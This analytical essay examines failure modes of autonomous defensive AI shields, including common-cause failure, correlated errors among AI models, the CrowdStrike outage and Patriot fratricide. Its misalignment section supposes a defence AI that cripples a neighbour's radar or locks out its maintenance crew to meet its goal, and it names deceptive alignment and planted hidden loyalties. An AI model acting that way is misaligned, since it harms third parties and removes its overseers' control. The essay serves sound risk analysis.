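# Misalignment, Capture and False Alarms in Autonomous Defensive AI

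## Autonomous defensive AI and the ways it can fail

Autonomous defensive AI is software that detects and stops attacks under rules people set beforehand, mostly without human involvement in individual decisions. The attack might be a missile, a drone swarm or malicious code, or, in more distant proposals, an engineered virus. Modest versions already protect warships, cities and office computers. Some strategists hope for far larger ones because they think AI could free rival states from a very old trap.

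In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state buys weapons for its own safety, its neighbours feel less safe and buy weapons too, and nobody ends up safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. How AI affects this balance is unclear. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, listed among the most important open questions whether AI tools such as drone swarms and software that finds security holes would help attackers or defenders more.

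### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his 1980s book on nanotechnology, thinks the question is badly put. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, starts from what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and on a large scale. He expects AI to multiply this capacity until states can build things nobody would budget for today, including defences so extensive that attacking them is no longer worthwhile. Rivals would build these defences in step and let one another check them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, describes verifiably defensive systems "at scales that make offense pointless".

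Missiles tend to cost less than the interceptors that stop them, but a defender can still succeed by spending far more than the attacker. Drexler argues in a footnote that talk of "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on roughly the same scale, while AI will make very lopsided deployments feasible. In a hypothetical case where a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $5 million, if each side spends $10 billion, the attacker has 10,000 missiles and the defender can stop only 2,000. If the defender spends $100 billion instead, it can stop 20,000, twice as many as the attacker has, even though stopping each missile still costs five times as much as the missile itself.

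But the attacker might not stay at $10 billion, because factories that make interceptors could also make missiles. A commenter on the LessWrong post *gradual paths to collective flourishing* paraphrases Drexler's answer: every kind of exchange has some ratio of offensive to defensive costs, and outsiders could rarely tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one in the past, but better verification could make this possible. The imbalance therefore depends on an agreement and a way to verify it. Drexler (2025) himself draws the link to Jervis in *Coercive Cooperation*. He expects AI to supply "precisely constrained weapon systems" that inspectors can recognise as defensive, which would move states from Jervis's most dangerous situation to his most stable one.

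The checking would rely on structured transparency, which *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) presents as a way to let inspectors learn particular facts while everything else stays secret. Its tools include automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors may ask and how often, permissions that several parties must grant together, and AI that searches protected data for warning signs agreed in advance.

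Drexler uses a stylised table of payoffs to explain why a state that might win an arms race would settle for this deal. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both race, the table lists plus or minus 100 for each, with a question mark. A state taking the figures literally would need to be more than 97.5% sure of winning before the race looked better than the deal, since its expected payoff from racing, 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability of winning, would have to exceed 95. Drexler admits that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

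The table leaves out the possibility that the defence fails. Let *q* be the chance that the shared defence fails so badly that a state loses everything, at −100. Cooperation is then worth 95 − 195*q*. At a 10% chance of failure it is worth 75.5, far more than an even-odds race, which is worth zero. The two are equal when *q* is about 49%. Even a rather unreliable shared defence would therefore be better than a race, especially since racing states would automate their defences too. But it has much less room for error when compared with the nuclear deterrence that states live with now. If deterrence is worth, say, 80 on the same scale, the shared defence is better only when *q* is below about 8%. Drexler considers deterrence fragile and would give it a lower number. The case for a shared defence therefore depends on how reliable it would be and how reliable deterrence is, and nobody has measured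 either.

Timing makes the first of them harder to estimate. Drexler expects governments to go on competing and to turn to defence late, when the risks have mounted, and he does not ask them to change course today. He thinks that realistic scenarios might compress the change in forces into months. A shield built that quickly would enter service with almost no record of success, or of failures to learn from. He expects many governments and outside analysts, all with AI help, to search the plans for flaws before anything is built. That would catch some faults, but it would help less with those that appear only when thousands of machines operate in real weather, with real crews and against a real adversary.

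There is also no blueprint to examine. Even a friendly guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, lists abstraction and density first among its warnings about his writing. Drexler says that any concrete scheme will be as complex as other society-wide systems, and he falls back on what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and steps in before anyone can make a pandemic organism. He concedes that this much power to intervene suggests "dystopian prospects", but answers that such prospects have many other sources and that governing power will need advanced AI in any case. Both points may be right, but a system with that much power can also be used against an election or a lawful government.

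### Active shields and Joy's objection

The idea dates to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler worried that replicators, tiny devices that copy themselves, might spread like bacteria. He proposed an active shield, an automated defence that detects and destroys threats by itself. The shield had to have built-in limits so that its owner could not easily use it to attack. The "precisely constrained" weapons of 2025 reflect the same idea.

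In an essay in the April 2000 issue of Wired, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, described the active shield as a form of immune system for the biosphere and warned that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He saw similar difficulties with shields against robots and engineered organisms. He thought these would come too late and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He also quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who guessed that a total missile defence might be possible in a century or so, but only through technology whose by-products would make ballistic missiles look primitive. Joy concluded that people should give up certain lines of research.

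He gives no mechanism for the autoimmune attack. The footnote to his sentence cites a paper on a legal point, that no company could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere and so liability law cannot restrain it. The comparison also doesn't support "nothing could prevent", because real immune systems have checks against attacking the body, and most people never develop an autoimmune disease. But the comparison does show a difference in scale. When one person's immune system goes wrong, the illness stays in one body, because everyone else has a separate immune system. A shield for the whole biosphere, or for a whole country, is one immune system that everybody shares, so its failure could harm everyone it covers.

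*Defend Against Physical Threats*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler helped to found, describes two traps. In the first, cheap technology lets a handful of people kill everyone. In the second, the world builds a protector strong enough to stop them, and the protector itself kills everyone, since "the greater the power, the greater the race to capture it". The institute still supports active shields, provided their parts watch and restrain one another, and says that people should be "aghast" at the surveillance the shields would involve.

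### How much a human decides

The term "defensive AI infrastructure" means a large network of sensors, software and interceptors or cyber tools that detects and stops attacks with little or no human decision in each case. It covers Drexler's proposal, the active shield and smaller systems like them. Such a network works in a repeating cycle in which sensors detect something, software classifies it, software or a person decides what to do, and an interceptor launches or a program closes a connection.

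A person can have one of three roles in that cycle. In the arrangement with the most human control, usually called "human in the loop", the system acts only after someone approves the action. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself unless someone stops it in time. With no human in the decision, people choose the rules and settings beforehand and read the log afterwards.

Human approval of every shot becomes harder as attacks grow. Suppose 10,000 drones and missiles arrive over ten minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to assess each one and authorise a shot. Each operator can handle 60, so the defence needs 167 operators, with no spare time for doubtful cases. Letting operators veto shots instead requires fewer of them, but a veto works only if the operator can notice a mistake, understand it and reach the switch before the interceptor launches. If the system fires eight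 seconds after detection and a person needs twenty to understand the screen, the operator can't use the veto in time. In cyber defence, where an intrusion may spread in well under a second, people often acknowledge that a human can't intervene in time.

Existing systems occupy all three positions, and some can switch between them:

- Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, has a mode in which the crew orders each launch and an automatic mode in which it fires unless the crew intervenes.
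- Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, can engage any incoming object that fits criteria its crew has set, and leaves the crew a veto.
- Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, works out where each rocket will land and singles out those heading for places worth protecting, and an operator normally approves the launch.
- Security software on company computers can kill a suspicious program at once and tell a human afterwards.

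None of these is close to the scale Drexler has in mind, though Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be a step towards it.

Taking people out of the decision makes it faster but also removes a safeguard. Foresight Institute points out that soldiers and police officers can refuse an illegitimate order, and that the world has expected them to since the Nuremberg trials. Automated enforcement lacks this safeguard unless someone builds it in, and the institute expects governments to deploy automated systems before anyone has learned how to do that.

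### Four failures

**Breakdown** is the simplest failure. The system stops working, or works so badly that it no longer protects anyone. The cause may be a faulty update, a loss of power or a situation the designers never imagined, and no one has to attack the system or intend harm. Every defence also has missed detections, which are real attacks that it does not report. A single missed detection is a limited failure, but a blind spot across the whole network amounts to a breakdown, even if every monitor shows the system working normally. Drexler expects verified defences under his plan to neutralise offensive weapons and keep new ones from appearing, so a state whose defences failed would have less to retaliate with, but its rival would also have less to attack with if inspections had worked.

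In a **false alarm**, the system runs as its builders intended and serves the purpose its owners gave it, but it reports an attack when there is none. It might mistake an airliner for a cruise missile, or a hospital's backup software for an intruder copying files. Designers can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the system acts, but it will then miss more real attacks. If the system is sold on the promise that nothing gets through, they will be under pressure to accept weaker evidence and therefore more false alarms.

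**Misalignment** is harder to spot, because the system may be both healthy and well informed. It competently pursues a goal that differs from the one intended by its legitimate principals, the people it properly answers to. Suppose the developers trained a network to keep the number of successful attacks at zero. The network might lower the expected number by crippling a neighbour's radar, or by locking out the maintenance crew, whose work takes batteries offline. Both actions serve the goal as the training defined it, though no one asked for either. Drexler disputes the premise, arguing that highly capable AI need not be a unified agent with goals of its own.

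**Capture** occurs when someone without legitimate authority gains control of the system, or someone with authority uses it for illegitimate ends. A foreign intelligence service might take control with stolen credentials, or a president might order the system to treat the opposition's communications as an attack. The system may sense correctly and obey perfectly, in which case its obedience causes the harm.

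A captured defence serves its captor's plan, whereas a misaligned one serves no one's. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated principals, would look like misalignment to the defence ministry, but it is capture if somebody planted it. An enemy who feeds fake radar returns to a sound network combines a false alarm with partial capture, because the enemy causes the alarm deliberately and gains some control over what the network does. Joy's autoimmune shield could be a false alarm, if it mistook harmless organisms for replicators, or misalignment, if it recognised them as harmless but destroyed them because its goal did not exempt them.

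Drexler acknowledges these dangers. A footnote to his synthesis lists the risks that remain with advanced AI, and most of them fit within the four failures. Distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those of its training, can cause breakdowns and false alarms. Reward hacking and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose, are forms of misalignment. So is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while that serves some other goal. Human misuse falls under capture. Drexler regards all of these risks as engineering and governance problems, not as inevitable results of capability. That is a fair point against Joy's "nothing could prevent". It is less reassuring about a shield that states put up within months, because engineers may be told to switch it on before they have solved these problems.

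### Two rival states and a single point of failure

Two hypothetical rivals, State A and State B, illustrate the differences. State A has 1,000 interceptor batteries around its cities and bases, and cyber defences that guard its power grid, banks and military networks. Copies of one AI model run all of these systems. One supplier built and maintains the model, and one update channel carries new versions to every copy overnight. Together, the copies examine a million observations a day, almost all of them harmless. An officer can veto a missile launch if there is time, but the cyber defences act without human approval. State B has the same arrangement, with its own model, supplier and update channel. The two networks share no parts, but each closely monitors the other.

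State A had sensible reasons to build it this way. Its engineers have only one model to test, and when they find a weakness, they can fix it everywhere by morning. Two suppliers would have cost more, and their systems would have given conflicting readings of the same events.

If a radar fails at one site, State A loses one of its 1,000 batteries, but if the same fault arrives in an update, it loses all of them. A single point of failure is a part whose failure disables or corrupts the whole system. State A has at least three, which are the model, the supplier and the update channel. Having a single point of failure is a property of the arrangement rather than a fifth kind of failure, and it determines how far any of the four kinds can spread. State A could have one for decades without anything going wrong, and it could also have weekly breakdowns that never spread beyond one battery.

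Under the current arrangement, each of the four can become a total loss, meaning that the whole network stops protecting State A or begins to act against it. A bad update can blind every battery on the same night. If the model mistakes an unusual pattern in the upper atmosphere for a missile, every copy whose sensors detect the pattern will make the same mistake, so agreement among 300 batteries is little better evidence than a report from one. A goal that went slightly wrong in training is slightly wrong in every copy, including those guarding the military networks through which officers would send a correction. Whoever holds the supplier's signing keys, the digital credentials that mark an update as genuine, can take over 1,000 batteries with a single update.

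Drexler would object that this is bad design, and that a sound system would combine diverse components, none of them critical. State A's generals might agree and order a second model from another supplier. How much safer this made the system would depend on how much the second model actually differed from the first.

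## Single points of failure and the limits of redundancy

The usual remedy for a single point of failure is to add spares. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used an imaginary suspension bridge to show how much spares can achieve. The bridge needs five cables to stay up. Each cable has a 1-in-365 chance of breaking on any given day, and a crew replaces broken cables within a day. The web edition includes a note about an error in his figures, so the calculation is worth redoing.

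With five cables, the bridge falls the first time any of them breaks, which takes about 73 days on average. With six, it falls only if two break on the same day. Each pair has a 1 in 133,225 (365 × 365) chance of doing so, and six cables make 15 pairs, so the chance of collapse is about 1 in 8,900 a day and the bridge lasts about 24 years on average. With ten, six have to break on the same day. There are 210 ways to pick six cables out of ten, and each set of six has a (1/365)⁶ chance of breaking on the same day, so the chance of collapse is about 1 in 11 trillion a day and the bridge lasts about 31 billion years on average.

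That last figure is not credible, because multiplying the chances together is correct only if the cables break independently, and real cables hang in the same wind over the same river. Suppose that 1% of each cable's breaks come from an earthquake that snaps all ten cables at once. Since each cable breaks about once a year, such an earthquake brings down the bridge about once every 100 years. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes several supposedly separate parts fail together.

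| Cables | Average life if all breaks are independent | Average life if 1% of each cable's breaks take every cable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 74 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 20 years |
| 7 | 3,800 years | 97.5 years |
| 10 | 31 billion years | 100 years |

The sixth and seventh cables are still well worth buying. The next three together add only two and a half years to the bridge's life, and a thousand more would add nothing noticeable. To make the bridge last a million years, its builders would have to reduce the earthquake's share of breaks from one in a hundred to one in a million.

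State A's 1,000 batteries share one model, supplier and update channel, so they are exposed to common causes of the same kind.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, protective software from the American security company CrowdStrike failed in this way around the world. The program, Falcon, monitors computers for intruders. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can start early and monitor other programs, but a crash there brings down the whole machine.

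Shortly after 04:00 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines running its Falcon security software a small configuration file describing new attack techniques. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of data, but the code on the machines supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the 21st from memory past the end of the data, and Windows crashed. Many machines then restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

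CrowdStrike had tested this type of file before, but the earlier files accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The program that checked new files was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 items would be there. Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon itself for safety, but they had no such choice with these files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once so that customers could keep up with new attacks.

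CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, fewer than 1% of those in use, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. A machine that can't start usually can't download a repair, so technicians had to go from one machine to the next, start each in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

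In Drexler's bridge example, the crew always finishes within a day, but a common-cause failure can overwhelm repair crews. If State A has 20 crews that can each restore two batteries a day, one broken battery is back within hours, but a thousand take 25 days, assuming the crews' own computers still work.

A configuration file and a mistaken check caused the outage, with no attacker or AI involved. The outage also gives some support to using diverse software. Macs and Linux computers kept running, and so did Windows machines that used a competitor's software. A hospital with the faulty product on half of its computers and a competitor's on the other half would have kept the second half running. But putting both products on every computer would have made things worse, because a fault in either could then crash the machine. State A would make the same mistake if it gave every battery two models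 and allowed either one to shut the battery down.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

To guard against shared flaws, Drexler proposed design diversity, in which parts of different design do the same job, so that a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the others. For software, this usually means having several teams write the same program without talking to each other. If the programs fail independently, the chance that they all fail together shrinks as quickly as it did for the cables.

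In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption on a simple missile defence program. The program reads radar reflections and signals the launch of an interceptor if it determines that they come from a threat. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

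Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teacher. For example, some students who had to check whether three points lay on a straight line remembered that the angle between them could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

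The experiment used students, short programs and a single problem, and the researchers warned that the result might not apply to other problems. They concluded only that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

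Difficult cases can greatly reduce the benefit of a second model. Suppose State A buys a second model from another supplier. Both models catch every ordinary attack, but 2% of attacks are difficult, and each model misses half of those, or 1% of all attacks. If the misses were independent, the models would both miss the same attack once in 10,000. But all the misses are among the difficult attacks, and a quarter of those get past both models, or 50 in every 10,000 attacks. The second model has halved the number of missed attacks, though State A's generals may have expected it to cut them a hundredfold.

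The general formula goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s. If *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) are the chances that each model misses attack *x*, then

P(both miss) = E[*m*₁] × E[*m*₂] + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂),

where E is the average over all attacks and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two models find the same attacks difficult. In the example, the first term is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0049, so nearly all of the danger comes from the part that an assumption of independence leaves out. Covariance can also be negative, if each model is strong where the other is weak. That would be better than independence, but State A would have to look for such a pair deliberately.

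Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula to AI systems that write, defend and test software. He argues that buying from different suppliers no longer guarantees different mistakes, since suppliers may train their models on much the same public data, start from the same base model or use the same tools. Two companies can be legally, financially and managerially separate and still sell systems with the same blind spot. Ghanem says that nobody has yet measured how often mistakes are shared across all three jobs at once. Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes in other tasks.

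### Shared mistakes among AI models

In June 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile defence experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs by themselves. The study combined five agents with 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million trials. But two or more programs failed together on 429 trials, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required and which can be different.

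Redundancy still helped. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Part of this threefold drop came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all the programs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Most groups (68%) never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, almost as many as the typical faulty program, because at least two of their three members usually shared a flaw, which a majority vote cannot correct.

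Models that answer questions show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

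State A's generals would naturally buy the two best models on the market, and they might be right to, even if those models tend to make the same mistakes. Two excellent models each make fewer mistakes, so fewer attacks may get past both of them than past two mediocre models whose mistakes are unrelated. But the generals would be wrong to multiply the two error rates to get the shield's failure rate, because that assumes the models' mistakes are independent.

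Part of the agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose them more often than a random guesser. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They also estimated how differently each pair of models produces text by measuring how much better a program compresses the two models' answers together than separately. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086, so choosing unlike models roughly halved the excess agreement. The relationship was fairly weak across the 38 models tested, so a compression test would be a poor guide to any particular pair.

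Adding more models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

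Redundant AI models can also all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the strongest available to small free ones. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, Chen estimated that this should happen on only about 2%. Pairwise comparisons can underestimate shared failures because two groups of models can have identical agreement between every pair and still differ in how often all of them fail at once. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the finding rests on just 17 problems and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure shared by every model. But an engineer who checked State A's models only two at a time could miss a shared failure that would blind the entire network.

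These experiments tested models on school mathematics and Colombian law, which may produce more or fewer shared mistakes than radar data. They still undermine the assumption that models from different brands fail independently. State A would have to measure how often its two models miss the same attacks, by testing them on attacks as realistic as it can make.

Testing would prove little about a shield that must almost never fail. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at very high levels of reliability. Suppose that each of State A's two models makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 observations. If the mistakes are independent, both models will make one on the same observation once in 10 billion. The network handles a million observations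 a day, so engineers would need about 27 years of traffic to expect a single joint mistake. Testing might quickly expose a strong correlation between the models' mistakes, but it could not confirm the one-in-10-billion rate soon enough to be useful.

A better second check may come from the fixed analysis programs and mathematical proofs that Ghanem points to. They don't learn from the same data as a trained model, so they don't inherit the same blind spots, at least for the faults they cover. State A could use an ordinary physics program to check whether an object's speed and path are possible for a missile. The program would have no information about an enemy's new decoy, and it would rely on the same radar as the model, so if the radar is wrong, both will probably be wrong.

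Using diverse systems also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Two of Knight and Leveson's examples had a safe fallback. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its wing flaps. When they disagreed, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. Swedish railways used two programs for their signals and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. A missile shield has no comparable fallback. If its two models disagree about an incoming object, holding fire may lose a city and firing may destroy an airliner. How to combine the answers of several systems is a question for the design of safeguards.

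### Many shields instead of one

Even if State A's network is diverse, one government is still in charge of it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries about a much larger version of this problem, a world government strong enough to protect everyone. Foresight Institute reports his warning that such a government would be a single point of failure, and that if it destroyed itself, it could quickly destroy civilisation too. When there are many powers and one destroys itself, others can take over its place and resources. Hanson suspects that the temptation to create central control is the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that would explain why humans have found no alien civilisations.

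The Great Filter part is a guess that is hard to test. The rest of the argument is sound, but it addresses how bad a central protector's failure would be, not how likely it is. Several rival powers could also destroy civilisation by fighting each other. If a central protector had a 1% chance of total failure in a century and the rivals had a 10% chance of a war that killed everyone, the central protector would be safer despite being a single point of failure, but nobody knows the real probabilities. Foresight Institute also objects on practical grounds that states expecting a world takeover might attack to prevent it, so the attempt itself could start a war it was meant to avoid.

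The institute instead proposes what it calls multipolar active shields, in which several parties would run separate shields that watch for attacks and also watch one another. It wants the shields to be "mutually suspicious", so that nobody has to assume any one of them is incorruptible. If one goes rogue, the others must together have enough force to stop it. All parties would agree on the rules, test them in simulation and switch on their shields at the same time. Military alliances could serve as an early model, since the other members can act together against one that misbehaves.

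The number of shields matters a good deal. With two equal shields, like those of State A and State B, a rogue shield faces one opponent of its own size, and the outcome is uncertain. With five equal shields, a single rogue shield faces four opponents. If two go rogue together, three remain to oppose them, and if three do, the scheme has failed.

Suppose that each of the five shields has a 2% chance of going rogue in a given year. If these chances are independent, at least one will do so in about 9.6% of years, nearly five times the rate for a single shield, because there are five control rooms to break into and five sets of staff to bribe. But three or more will go rogue in the same year only about 0.008% of the time, or once in roughly 13,000 years. The extra entry points can be worthwhile if the remaining shields can contain each failure, but not if a single rogue shield can destroy a city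 before the others react.

Common causes of failure invalidate this calculation, as they did for the bridge. If one-tenth of each shield's 2% annual risk comes from a fault that affects all five, they will all go rogue together once in 500 years on average. A shared fault is quite plausible under the institute's plan, which calls for every party to work from open, jointly agreed rules. The plan compares the scheme to a blockchain such as Ethereum, where participants enforce a single set of rules. An ambiguous rule could make every shield act wrongly at once, even if the parties had built them differently. Openness would help outsiders find such a mistake, and it might still be better than five secret designs, but it isn't a substitute for parts that fail differently. If the shields ran on models from one supplier, a malicious update could also reach all of them.

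The parties would also have to cooperate much more than their mutual suspicion suggests. Five shields form ten pairs, and ten shields form 45. Each pair needs some way to tell a test from an attack and a broken sensor from a hidden one. The parties have to share enough information to check one another without revealing how to defeat their own defences. They also have to deploy together, because a state that deploys early might be able to disarm its rivals, which gives them a reason to strike before it finishes. Foresight Institute calls this a first-strike instability and admits that it has "no simple answer". It also greatly fears that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover, but it wants to try anyway because it expects the world to end up otherwise with automated enforcement that has hardly any internal controls.

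Shields that guard against one another may attack one that is working properly. For the scheme to work, each shield must be ready to treat another as an attacker and act before a rogue can do much harm. But for the first few seconds, a working shield firing at a real threat may look very much like a rogue one. Waiting to be sure lowers the risk of attacking it by mistake, but may leave the other shields too little time to contain a real takeover.

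## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft

Air-defence crews already have to judge within seconds whether something in the sky is attacking them, and some have killed people on their own side. Soldiers call an attack on their own or allied people or equipment fratricide. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot ran on conventional software, not modern AI, but its crews were in much the same position as State A's officers would be. A computer displayed what the radar had found, and the crews had little time and almost no experience of real attacks to help them judge whether it was right.

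### How a battery tells friend from enemy

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. Software links successive echoes from one object into a track, a record of the object's past positions and predicted path. It then classifies the track by comparing the object's speed, height and path with those of known threats. A ballistic missile climbs and falls in a steep arc, which aircraft don't normally do. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, is easier to confuse with a friendly jet, because a jet returning to an airfield behind the battery also flies straight towards the radar.

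These measurements suggest what the object is but not which side it belongs to. To determine that, the battery uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it transmits a coded challenge and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, or the battery may have missed the reply.

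Two people in the Patriot control station handle each engagement. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes their roles. A tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, while an assistant helps with identification and fires the interceptor. Their display shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. Bertuccelli allows about 50 to 100 seconds in total: 20 for detecting a launch, 10 to 60 for checking and identifying the track, and 20 for choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor. The Iraqi missiles he considered took three to seven minutes to arrive.

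Patriot's automatic mode leaves the crew only a veto, though they can also abort an interceptor in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American shield of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and commanders would have accepted great risks. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews turned it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came too fast for people to control each step. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks the Army came home trusting the mode far too much.

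### Three incidents in Iraq

Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* summarises the British inquiry. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and could not see the wider airspace. IFF also failed, either on the aircraft or at the battery. The inquiry also criticised the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles in use around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. Broad rules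 could catch a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had, but they also cover more friendly aircraft.

Two days later, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that a defensive system can cause a false alarm in a friendly aircraft just by switching on its radar.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare for an engagement and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic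 mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot.

Accounts differ on who made the decision to fire. A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings quotes, describes the operator approving the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's account, nobody knowingly approved a shot, because the order to prepare the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. A more careful operator might have saved the pilot if the first account is right, whereas Hawley's account implies that the commanders' new safeguard had a hidden flaw. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch, a recommendation Hawley considered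 unfair hindsight.

The Air Force then took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so a false alarm had in effect taken Patriot out of the war, although the equipment still worked. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But the board found three serious shortcomings:

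- Mode IV, the encrypted military form of IFF, performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information. A battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but crews actually faced nine missiles among about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

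The board recommended more operator control, better links between systems, and safe corridors for aircraft returning to base.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the fratricide rate as 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by American units were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The risk per flight was much lower than the share of engagements, at two losses in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500.

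### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of real attacks among everything it observes, is low. If each coalition flight and each missile counts as one observation, the base rate in Iraq was 9 in 41,009, or about one in 4,600.

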